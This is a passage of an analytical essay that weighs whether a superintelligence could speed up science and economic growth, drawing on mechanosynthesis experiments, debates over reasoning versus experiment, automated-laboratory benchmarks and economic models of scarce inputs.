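### The Nanofactory Collaboration's timetable

Freitas and Ralph Merkle began organizing a group in 2000 to build Drexler's factory. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, assemble parts under computer control, run millions of assembly lines in parallel, and finally build a factory that could copy itself. They hoped to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to see nanofactories on sale by 2030, assuming funding of $1 million to $5 million a year. The group estimated that its members contributed time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year until 2007 and about $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010.

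Nearly all the results were calculations. In 2007 the group completed a three-year study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools that together were supposed to build diamond, graphene and more of the same tools. In 2008 Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, began a five-year experimental programme with about $3 million in funding. He gave up on diamond after ten months. Experimenters could rarely get an image showing individual atoms on the diamond surface, so they couldn't check whether a tool had placed anything. Moriarty's team moved to silicon and used a microscope tip to flip pairs of surface atoms back and forth by mechanical force, which was a real achievement but still far from a factory.

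The calculations were not very reliable either. Quantum mechanics describes chemical bonds extremely well, but the work of solving its equations exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons, so chemists use approximations. With the most common one, density functional theory, a system ten times as large typically takes about a thousand times as long, and a good simulation can take a computing cluster days or weeks. In 2004 Mann, Peng, Freitas and Merkle simulated a germanium-tipped tool placing a pair of carbon atoms on diamond, and the tool failed four times out of five. In a later, more elaborate simulation it succeeded every time, and without an experiment it was hard to know which result to believe.

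The group continued its work after 2011 but stopped publishing journal papers, so the field looked inactive to outsiders. *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a post by one of the researchers, explains that the group filed patent applications instead. Some of the researchers had joined Nanofactory Corporation, which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017, according to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*. Nanofactory's successor, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, also received money from the Canadian government. In 2025 Freitas and Merkle published the detailed plans they had written between 2008 and 2010, which they list in *Nanofactory Roadmap*.

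### Carbon on silicon

At the end of 2025 the Ottawa company published a new technique for mechanosynthesis. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes a microscope that reverses the usual arrangement, in which a sharp tip moves over a flat surface. In the inverted microscope, a flat silicon chip moves over a surface on which tall molecules stand upright, and each molecule is both a sharp tip and a tool. The team used these molecules to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip.

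The next step was to add atoms, which Cowie, Deimert and colleagues reported in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026). They first used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, leaving two reactive spots. They then removed a protective iodine atom from a tool, exposing a pair of carbon atoms. With the voltage off, they moved the chip towards the tool, 50 picometres deeper on each attempt, until a bond formed. When they pulled the chip away, the carbon pair detached from the tool and settled across the two spots. They repeated the procedure to make an X from nine pairs, and they also lengthened pairs into chains of four carbon atoms.

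| Step in the longest sequence | Successes | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Place one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |

If the steps are independent, the whole sequence of eight atoms should succeed about 70% of the time. Calculation alone would not have given these numbers. The bond that had to break almost always did, even though its calculated strength differed by only about 1% from that of the bond that had to hold.

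Smalley was partly right about the chemistry. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, pressed the same kind of tool against bare silicon without preparing the spot. It left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and it often tore out a silicon atom instead. After the chemists replaced one of the tool's germanium atoms with carbon and shortened the tool's legs, it removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts. Making a reaction reliable required careful design of both the tool and the surface, as Smalley would have expected, but it did not require an enzyme or water. *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay sympathetic to Drexler, treats the experiments as the beginning of an answer to whether mechanical control of reactions can be reliable outside biology. Drexler now has the stronger argument on that narrow question.

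The experiments provide much less evidence about factories. The team placed carbon at 4 kelvin, in a vacuum, on silicon rather than diamond. The cold suppresses the shaking that worried Jones, although removing silicon atoms also worked at 77 kelvin. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms sometimes rearranged into a new structure, another problem that had worried Jones.

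Reliability also falls far short of what an assembler would need. Building Freitas's 70-million-atom assembler two atoms at a time would take 35 million steps. For an even chance of finishing without a mistake, no more than about one step in 50 million could fail. The best step in the table failed about once in 37 attempts, which is more than a million times too often. A real machine could tolerate some errors and repair others, and Blue and colleagues did carry out a simple repair by removing a few stray atoms. Larger building blocks would help too, and the Foresight Institute's *Molecular Manufacturing Architectures Report* (2023) includes a design for a printer that positions ready-made molecular blocks. Even with these options, the gap is still significant.

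Other laboratories were moving atoms faster, in less demanding ways. Ynet (2026) reported that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had arranged about 40,000 atoms inside a crystal according to a plan, though the method starts from a finished crystal. At a Chinese conference on atomic manufacturing, the physicist Chen Hui said that probes of the kind used to move single atoms were precise, but that efficiency and repeatability were still among the bottlenecks (ScienceNet, 2026). Chen said automation and AI-assisted control were worth pursuing. In AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory describe a system that manipulates individual molecules.

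### What slow human progress can show

Defenders of the premise reply that forty years of slow human progress are weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do. This objection has some merit, because for most of that time only a few dozen researchers worked on mechanosynthesis, many of them part-time, with less money than a single large laboratory spends in a year. A superintelligence could examine far more tools and reactions than they did, and it might find better approximations for the quantum chemistry. Even if some simulations still took weeks, it could run many at once.

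The human record is more informative about what kind of work was slow. Moriarty's team failed on diamond because it lacked a dependable way to see the surface, not because it needed a cleverer tool design. The Ottawa group needed special chips, newly synthesized molecules and hundreds of trials to learn which bond would break. Better reasoning would surely have saved some of those trials, but nobody has published an account of how the years between 2008 and 2026 were divided between thinking, building and waiting. That division matters more to the moderate form of the premise than the total number of years does. An extremely fast thinker could have finished in under two years if nine tenths of the time went on thinking, but would still have needed about sixteen if only a tenth did.

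The defenders' other argument is that living cells already copy themselves, which is strong evidence that self-copying molecular machinery is possible. Some bacteria do it in 15 to 20 minutes, only about ten times slower than Freitas's assembler, using molecular machines that nobody designed. But self-copying does little by itself to relieve scarcity. A bacterium that doubled every 20 minutes without interruption would outweigh the Earth in about two days, but this never happens because the food runs out. A brewer with a tank full of microbes still has to pay for sugar, cooling and cleaning.

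Cells may matter more as a starting point. In his exchange with Smalley, Drexler proposed beginning with molecular machines that assemble themselves in liquid, then using them to build systems with more mechanical control. He cited protein engineering as one area of progress, and AI has since transformed it. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing new proteins by computer and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for an AI system that predicts protein structures. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, counts AI-designed proteins, folded DNA structures and automated laboratories among the foundations that now exist, but calls the nanofactory itself a long-term goal.

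Designed proteins would give a superintelligence an easier route than the Ottawa microscope in one respect, because cells can make them in enormous numbers. But proteins are soft and most work in water, while the machines in *Nanosystems* are stiff and dry, so protein machines would eventually have to build the stiff, dry ones. Drexler sketched that transition in 2003 and called it a "multistage systems engineering effort". No laboratory had completed it by the end of 2026.

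## Whether thinking can replace experiment, 1993 to 2026

A superintelligence could skip trials like those in Ottawa if it could work out their results by reasoning alone. Vinge suggested in 1993 that very fast minds would work out many results this way.

### Simulating the world instead of trying it

Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint of his 1993 essay, observed that evolution has to test every change on living animals, so "the world acts as its own simulator". People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected machines to run such simulations much faster than people, and to leave people as far behind as people have left other animals.

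A simulation works out the consequences of what its makers put into it. Engineers can test a bridge on a computer because other people have measured the strength of steel. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became stronger than any earlier chess program just by playing against itself, because the rules of chess completely describe how the pieces move. Nobody can write down equally complete rules for a liver cell. If a model of the cell leaves out an enzyme that nobody has discovered, running the model faster will not correct the resulting error.

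Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes "virtual cell" models, a present-day version of Vinge's idea, which aim to predict how cells respond to drugs and genetic changes without any laboratory work. The models learn from existing laboratory data, so they are probably most reliable for experiments that resemble past ones, where there is the least left to learn.

### Kelly on "thinkism"

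Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the best-known response to the idea that thinking can replace experiment in 2008. In *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium, he used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He quoted a scenario in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding within hours, emails orders to laboratories that make proteins, and has the parts of a nanomachine two days later. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. *Think Twice* (2013), an unsigned reply, addresses most of his points.

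Kelly argued that nobody, however intelligent, could work out how the human body functions by reading everything scientists have published, because the necessary data don't exist yet. *Think Twice* replies that people often overlook what they could already have found out. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, but nobody used them to discover cells until the seventeenth century. The delay is a good example of slow thinking, although somebody still had to build the microscope and look. Another example, a study in which half of the respondents recognized Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, is weaker because they already knew his face. Picking one familiar face out of a thousand takes only about ten bits of information, and someone who had never seen Napoleon could not have drawn him from those 42 pixels.

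Kelly also argued that a cell's metabolism cannot be sped up, so experiments on living things take days, months or years. *Think Twice* suggests building chemical networks that imitate a cell but run faster. It adds that a treatment for ageing might only have to repair damage, without anyone understanding the whole cell. The repair argument is stronger, since engineers built useful steam engines before physicists understood heat. A faster imitation of a cell helps less, because researchers must test it against real cells, at the real cells' pace, before they can trust it.

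Kelly's third example, which Amodei later cited too, was physicists' need for particle colliders. *Think Twice* proposes shrinking experiments, for instance by dropping a grain of diamond inside a tiny vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. A 56-metre fall takes 3.4 seconds and a fall of a twentieth of a millimetre takes about three thousandths of a second, so a thousand small drops can be done in the time of one large drop. But physicists build colliders to reach high energies, and a smaller falling weight doesn't help with that. A superintelligence might design a much more compact collider, but somebody would still have to build it.

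Finally, *Think Twice* points to robots that test 1,536 chemicals at once. They produce far more results per day, but each test still takes as long as it would alone.

*Think Twice* accepts that real experiments must confirm a model. Once they have, a superintelligence could run the model at millions of times the speed of the real world, much as bridge designers rely on calculations. This is a substantial advantage because each fact needs checking only once. Kelly expected AI to speed up discovery significantly. His argument works well against predictions of a transformation within days, but his advice to "relax" doesn't follow, because he didn't estimate how long the necessary experiments would take.

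### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) makes a much bolder claim about how much can be learned from existing data. In its story, the average IQ is 140 and the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second. After a month and a half, people have about four million bits, which encode a picture from another universe. Another picture follows every ten years, and from the first few they work out most of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, perhaps not as its leading hypothesis but as one "under direct consideration".

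Yudkowsky accepted that one extra bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability. Ten bits can single out at most one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, but a webcam frame contains millions of bits. He is right that people fall far short of this limit. However, only bits that bear on the question count toward it, and most of the bits in a picture of an apple concern its color, the lighting and the background.

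In his own story, a planet full of geniuses studies the first picture for ten years and still cannot decide between two kinds of theory. New data from the second picture rule out one of them within 128 bits, which take two minutes to arrive.

The blogger titotal, who has a doctorate in computational physics, examined the claim in detail in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). The first few video frames are extremely informative. Two pictures of a slightly rotated apple suggest a solid object in three dimensions, and a third can reveal that it is accelerating. After that, new frames quickly become less informative, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

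Even Newton's theory, in which all masses attract one another, is hard to discover this way. Two apples filmed falling side by side show no sign of attracting each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and each accelerates towards the other at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal gives an acceleration about ten times too small, which doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times as hard. To measure the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed balls weighing about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

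The difference between Newton's theory and Einstein's is smaller still. At the Earth's surface, relativity corrects Newtonian gravity by a fraction of about GM/rc², where G is the gravitational constant, M and r are the Earth's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light:

GM/rc² = (3.99 × 10¹⁴) / (6.37 × 10⁶ × 8.99 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

This is 7 parts in 10 billion, or 0.7 nanometres over a fall of one metre. If a webcam shows that metre across 1,000 pixels, each pixel covers a millimetre, which is more than a million times the difference.

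A sharper camera would not be enough, because moving the apple about two millimetres closer to the Earth's center strengthens Newtonian gravity by the same 7 parts in 10 billion. An observer who did not already know the Earth's mass and radius extremely precisely would measure a slightly stronger pull and have no reason to suspect relativity.

Yudkowsky's claim survives if it means only that a superintelligence would think of general relativity. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it, and a mind that explored enough mathematics could probably write down Einstein's equations without seeing an apple at all. But thinking of a theory is very different from knowing that it is true. By Bayes's rule,

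new odds = old odds × (probability of the data under one theory / probability of the data under the other).

Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same three frames, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A defender can reply that relativity might look simpler than Newton's theory to a mind used to curved geometry, which would raise relativity's odds before the mind saw any data. This is more plausible if the mind already knows that the speed of light is the same for every observer, which the frames of the apple don't show.

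titotal had also played a trick on the reader. Both of the pictures that illustrate the article, an apple and a field of grass, came from computer graphics whose code contained neither theory of gravity. A superintelligence that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world in the pictures.

### Many theories, the same data

Philosophers of science call this problem underdetermination. Many theories can fit the same observations, so the observations alone do not determine which is true. The apple might fall because an enormous unseen mass attracts it, because the camera is in an accelerating spaceship, because the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or because objects naturally speed up. Intelligence helps to list such theories and discard the clumsy ones. To choose among the rest, somebody has to find a situation where their predictions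 differ.

Three kilometres up in a balloon, gravity is about 0.1% weaker than on the ground, so in the time an apple falls one metre at ground level, it would fall about a millimetre less in the balloon. A webcam that could not detect relativity could just about detect this difference, which would not exist if the ground's pull were constant. An ordinary physicist with a balloon could therefore learn that gravity weakens with height, while a superintelligence with a fixed camera could not.

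The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used much the same reasoning to predict two planets, and it took telescopes to show that he was right about only one. In the 1840s, he concluded that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off its predicted orbit, and observers soon found Neptune. He later explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but observers never found the planet he proposed. Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the drift of 43 arcseconds a century in 1915.

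Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from Einstein in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on their book's website. The page argues that careful thinkers could accept general relativity before astronomers tested it during the solar eclipse of 1919, because it already explained Mercury's orbit. (It puts the wait at eight years, but the finished theory came less than four years before the eclipse.) They are right that good reasoners can learn a great deal from old data, but Einstein could do without a new experiment only because astronomers had spent generations measuring Mercury's position.

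### Fewer and better experiments

The same page concedes that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, since they would sometimes have to wait for results. Its main argument is that thinking reduces how many results they have to wait for. A good reasoner can design a quicker test, combine several tests and separate their data afterwards, or build a device that works whichever of the reasoner's ten best guesses is right.

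A standard puzzle shows how much this can save. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 flasks is contaminated and a test takes a day. Testing one flask a day takes about 512 days on average. Testing a mixture of drops from half the flasks shows which half contains the contaminated one, and repeated halving finds it in ten days. An experimenter can find it in one day by numbering the flasks in binary, using ten digits, and testing ten mixtures at once. The first mixture contains drops from every flask whose first digit is 1, the second from every flask whose second digit is 1, and so on. The next day, the pattern of positive and negative results gives the contaminated flask's number in binary.

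Thought alone has cut the search from 512 days to one, but it can't shorten it further. Guaranteeing success takes at least ten yes-or-no tests, by the same halving rule that Yudkowsky stated, and the search can't end before a test has finished.

More generally, suppose a project needs a total time t for thinking and n rounds of experiments that must follow one another, each lasting d. The project takes

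T = t + nd.

A project with two years of thinking and 18 three-month rounds of experiment takes six and a half years. Instant thinking would reduce this to four and a half. If better planning also cut the 18 rounds to three, the project would take nine months. Kelly assumes that the number of rounds stays large and the length of each stays nearly fixed. *Think Twice* predicts that both will fall sharply, and speculates that a superintelligence might need ten experiments where people need a thousand. The moderate form of the premise requires something close to that in almost every field, while the weak form requires only that the number of rounds falls somewhat in many fields.

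Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as a case of people noticing a bottleneck and removing it. The project finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, and researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years with improved methods and equipment. This shortened the schedule by only 13%, but a project that started with the improved methods might have taken a small fraction of the time. As with mechanosynthesis, how much time a superintelligence could have saved depends on how much of the project was spent thinking.

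### Deutsch's thesis

The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that anything the laws of nature permit is achievable, given the right knowledge. He reasoned that if some transformation were impossible no matter what anybody knew, that impossibility would be a regularity in nature, and so itself a law. *Think Twice* comes close to this view when it denies that a lesser intelligence can set definite limits on a greater one, except perhaps the laws of physics.

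Deutsch's thesis supports only half of the moderate form. It implies that every limit short of the laws of nature can be overcome, but not that this would happen quickly. A critic like Kelly can accept the whole thesis and still ask how long it would take to get "the right knowledge". Deutsch's own account of knowledge helps the critic. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people guess theories rather than derive them from data, and then try to refute them, often by experiment. A superintelligence could guess at an enormous rate but would still have to find out which guesses were false.

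Defenders can reply that knowing how to test a guess faster is also knowledge, so the length of an experiment is a permanent limit only where a law of nature fixes it. This is fair, but somebody has to discover the faster method and show that it works, which also takes time.

### Proofs and proteins in 2026

In 2026, the same kind of AI worked on both mathematics and laboratory science, which allowed a rough comparison between them. Frank (2026) reports in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* that OpenAI released more than 300 mathematical results in early October, a month after announcing that its machines had solved a long-standing problem about the equations that govern fluids. Some people concluded that AI would soon "solve physics" too.

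The problem about fluids shows why that conclusion is hasty. The mathematical question was what follows from the equations, and settling it required no experiment. Finding out whether a particular liquid obeys the equations, and how viscous it is, requires laboratory tests. Zitnik (2026) notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that, in general, a computer can check a candidate solution in mathematics at negligible cost, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. In the formula, d is close to zero for a mathematician, so an AI can use an enormous n.

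AI sped up the search for hypotheses in laboratory science. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) recounts that the microbiologist José Penadés asked the company's AI agent, Co-Scientist, how certain superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. His team had spent most of a decade on the problem and had not published the answer. Within two days Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations and ranked the right one first. But the team's years of work included the experiments that proved the answer, so the two periods are not comparable. Without those experiments, nobody would have known which of the five explanations to believe.

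In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, while two of Co-Scientist's did. Five drugs are too few to show much, because if exactly two of them work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time.

In a larger test, Anthropic's model Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心 in *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026). After screening, a laboratory tested 211 of them, and 17 met the target for binding. Computing replaced a large amount of laboratory work, because nobody had to make the other 317,789 proteins. But about 92% of the designs that passed the screening failed in the laboratory, and only the laboratory tests could show which ones.

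A survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggests that many now have more ideas than they can test, according to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026). About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved towards later stages such as physical experiments in the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The study recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that the respondents saved about seven hours a week by using AI. These answers fit Kelly's prediction fairly well, though they show what scientists believe about their work, not how fast they make discoveries.

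### What automated laboratories have gained

Automated laboratories can relieve this bottleneck by running more experiments and choosing them better. *Infrastructure First* (2026) reports that a mobile robot chemist carried out 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, while a person doing organic synthesis rarely manages more than about ten reactions a day. It also reports that Adam, a robot that studies yeast, can start up to 1,000 experiments a day, though this does not make the yeast grow faster.

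Faster experiments also make it easier to produce many mistakes. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) credits the A-Lab at Berkeley with making 36 target compounds in 17 days. But in 2024, outside chemists had already disputed whether the lab had discovered any new materials, because they distrusted its automated analysis of X-ray measurements.

The best evidence on how much algorithms help in choosing experiments is *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 63 comparisons from 42 studies. It reports the "acceleration factor", the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a given result divided by the number the algorithm needs. The median was 6. For example, a chemist who wants a material in the best 1% of the possibilities and chooses at random needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success, since 0.99⁶⁹ is about a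 half. An algorithm with an acceleration factor of 6 over random choice would need 11 or 12.

The gains varied widely. One system found good battery electrolytes with a third of the experiments, and another found the best catalysts with as few as a twentieth. The advantage tended to grow with the number of variables, which gives the premise some support because hard problems usually have many. However, most studies compared the algorithm with random choice, and many simulated the search by replaying old data. An experienced chemist does better than random choice, so the advantage over people is probably smaller than sixfold.

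Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) report a more modest result in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, in which an AI agent chose which chemical samples to measure. The agent reached the highest-yielding sample at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 in random order. This was also a replay of archived data. A perfect guesser would have needed one measurement, so the agent achieved only part of the reduction that better thinking could offer.

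Multiplying these gains does not show that a robot that works nine times as fast and needs a sixth of the experiments would make discoveries 54 times as fast. The gains have different baselines, and *AI for Science in Space* (2026) warns against merging such gains into a single factor. The two gains also conflict, because an algorithm chooses experiments well by learning from each result, and when a robot runs 86 experiments at once, the algorithm gets no results until they finish.

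None of these systems is a superintelligence, so their results don't show how far the number of experiments could eventually fall. They support the weak form of the premise, because choosing experiments better reduced the number needed by a factor of a few, and occasionally by a factor of twenty. *Think Twice* imagined a hundredfold reduction, from a thousand experiments to ten, but nobody had measured anything like that against expert scientists in real laboratories.

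Some of the remaining obstacles have little to do with reasoning. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a study of AI agents operating an atomic-force microscope, which probes a surface with a very fine tip. Agents that answered questions about the subject well did not reliably use the instrument well. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder.

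## Economic growth and scarce inputs, 1998 to 2026

Slow experiments limit science, and other scarce inputs limit the rest of the economy. Well before anyone raised the question about superintelligence, economists who were worried about oil and copper argued about whether ingenuity can make up for scarce inputs.

### Whether ingenuity can replace copper

In a 1974 lecture, the economist Robert Solow considered the fear that growth would end when natural resources ran out. He said that if people can easily replace these resources with other things, "the world can, in effect, get along without natural resources", but that if output per tonne of resources cannot rise above some ceiling, catastrophe is unavoidable. Solow thought the limited evidence favoured substitution.

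Julian Simon argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that shortages raise prices, and that high prices lead people to find new deposits, use less or invent substitutes, so they usually end up better supplied than before. The title refers to human ingenuity. In 1980 Simon had bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in 1990, after adjusting for inflation. All five were, though Ehrlich would have won the same bet in many other decades. Simon's argument resembles the moderate form of the premise, but it relies on a growing human population instead of a superintelligence, and he accepted that shortages could hurt people in the short run.

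Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen thought economists like Solow were ignoring thermodynamics. He argued in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) that all production turns concentrated, useful resources into dispersed waste. Workers and machines carry out this conversion, so they cannot replace the material they convert. His student Herman Daly compared Solow's position to baking a cake with a cook and a kitchen but no flour or eggs.

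Daly's complaint is fair for the formula Solow often used, which multiplies capital and resources together, each raised to a power. With powers of 0.7 and 0.3, an economy with 19 times as much capital could produce the same output with a thousandth of the resources. But even 19 times as many kitchens could not make a one-kilogram cake from a gram of flour. Still, people rarely buy things by weight, and Simon was right that they often find another way to get what they want. Telephone companies, for example, replaced heavy copper cables with thin glass fibres that carry far more calls. Although melting a tonne of steel takes a minimum amount of heat, no physical law sets a minimum amount of steel for a telephone call.

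### What economists told Vinge

In 1998 Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky two years earlier, hosted a discussion of Vinge's essay. Hanson denied that cleverer or faster minds would necessarily speed up growth. He argued that making some kinds of work cheaper enlarges the economy once, but doesn't by itself make it grow faster. As evidence, he said that growth had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster without much effect on growth.

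The software developer Hal Finney replied that computers still did too little of the world's thinking to matter, but would do most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that even if total thinking power determined how fast the economy grew, and kept growing as fast as computing did, output would double about every two years. That is growth of 41% a year, far faster than any large economy has managed, but a two-year doubling is still much slower than the timescale of days or months in Vinge's essay.

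Max More, the founder of the Extropians, objected that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would work at their usual pace. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He made an exception for a world that already had advanced robots and nanotechnology when superintelligence arrived, and the later argument for explosive growth is mostly about that case.

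In his reply, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that technology would plausibly produce superhuman intelligence and that progress would then become harder to understand. Neither claim is about how fast an economy can grow, so the reply left economists with little to test.

### Quiggin's knife-edge

In *Singularity draft review*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) asked what happens to an economy when one part improves much faster than the rest. When he ordered Kurzweil's 2005 book from the United States, it took six weeks to arrive by post, about as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship. He could have downloaded the text of many books in minutes.

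In Quiggin's analysis, the effect of cheaper computing on economic growth depends on how much more of it people buy as the price falls. If a 1% fall in the price leads them to buy over 1% more, the elasticity of demand is above one, and they spend a growing share of their income on computing. More and more of the economy then improves at the pace of computers. Quiggin's example was communications, where progress jumped from 4 or 5% a year to 70% around 1990 as the technology became digital. If the elasticity is below one, computing becomes almost free, people spend almost nothing on it, and the rest of the economy continues as before. Growth stays at around 3% only if the elasticity is very close to one, a result Quiggin called a knife-edge.

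Kurzweil had expected growth to accelerate. The think tank FAI found in *Kurzweilomics Revisited* that between 2002 and 2024 the US economy grew by more than 3.5% in only two years, 2004 and 2021. A housing bubble was starting in 2004, and the economy was recovering from a pandemic in 2021.

In October 2026 Quiggin reissued the review as *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), with a subtitle saying that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. The subtitle was poorly timed, since OpenAI had released hundreds of new mathematical results that month, but the argument about demand does not depend on that claim. He posted the review again in November in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), with a new introduction that applies the same test to AI. Information technology has kept a roughly constant share of the economy for decades, so the elasticity has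 been close to one. Quiggin thinks AI is slightly more likely to transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, than to take over the economy. If AI transforms only a few fields, he expects investors to lose most of the money they have put into giant data centres.

### One scarce input in a formula

A standard formula makes these arguments precise. Let X be the output of the tasks that machines have taken over, and Z the output of all other tasks. Both start at 1, and a is the share of total costs that goes to the automated tasks at the start. Total output is

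Y = [aXᵖ + (1 − a)Zᵖ]^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ,

and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0.5, then p is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 1 / (a/X + (1 − a)/Z).

Suppose the automated tasks make up half of the economy and become infinitely productive. The term a/X falls to zero and output is 1/0.5, or 2, so total output only doubles. If the automated tasks make up 90% of the economy, output is 1/0.1, a tenfold rise.

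The table shows what happens for other elasticities when the automated tasks make up half of the economy.

| Elasticity of substitution | Automated half 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30 | no ceiling |

When the elasticity is low, most of the possible gain comes from the first improvements in machine productivity. At an elasticity of 0.5, making machines ten times as productive achieves 82% of that gain, so a superintelligence could add at most the remaining 18%.

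The formula also clarifies the dispute about cakes. If the elasticity of substitution between flour and other inputs is below one, each unit of flour can yield only a limited amount of cake, as Daly said. If it is exactly one, as in the formula Solow used, a baker needs some flour but can make any amount of cake from it by adding enough of the other inputs. If it is above one, the baker can do without flour. Economies contain examples of all three cases, so no single elasticity describes every scarce input.

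These ceilings assume that the remaining tasks get no extra workers. If people did all the work at the start, and everyone displaced moves to a remaining task and does it equally well, then at an elasticity of 0.5, automating half the tasks raises output fourfold instead of twofold, and automating 90% raises it a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Tadepalli allows for this movement, which is why the ceiling on automated AI research was as high as 370-fold. The ceiling therefore depends on retraining as well as technology.

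### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to perform as it did in Beethoven's time. Musicians' pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or they would find other jobs. Concerts therefore become steadily more expensive compared with manufactured goods, as do teaching and nursing, an effect called Baumol's cost disease.

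The formula implies that when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, automated tasks take a smaller share of total spending as they become more productive. With an elasticity of 0.5, if the automated half becomes 100 times as productive, its share falls from 50% to 1%. Doubling its productivity again raises total output by only 0.5%. Growth then depends almost entirely on the tasks that machines don't do.

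Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones's estimate that the computing power on an ordinary desk has grown about 100-million-fold, yet the long-run growth rate of the US economy didn't change. A defender of the premise can answer that faster computers still couldn't do most jobs, whereas a superintelligence could. That is a good answer for office work, but a weaker one for jobs that need manual labor or materials.

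### Looking for signs of a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in US data, in a paper he first circulated in 2015. He reasoned that if information technology were replacing other inputs, the share of income going to owners of capital should be rising, information technology should make up a growing share of that capital, and productivity and wages should be accelerating. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. Both shares were rising, but so slowly that a singularity would still have been about a century away. His data predate modern AI, so they are good evidence about ordinary computers but much weaker evidence about machines that can do most intellectual work.

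Growth stayed steady for most of the twentieth century even though people had been automating work for 200 years. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones offered the cost disease as an explanation. Automation gives machines more of the work but also makes that work cheap, so spending shifts back to the work people still do. These two effects can roughly cancel out. They also showed that growth could become explosive if AI took over every task in both research and production.

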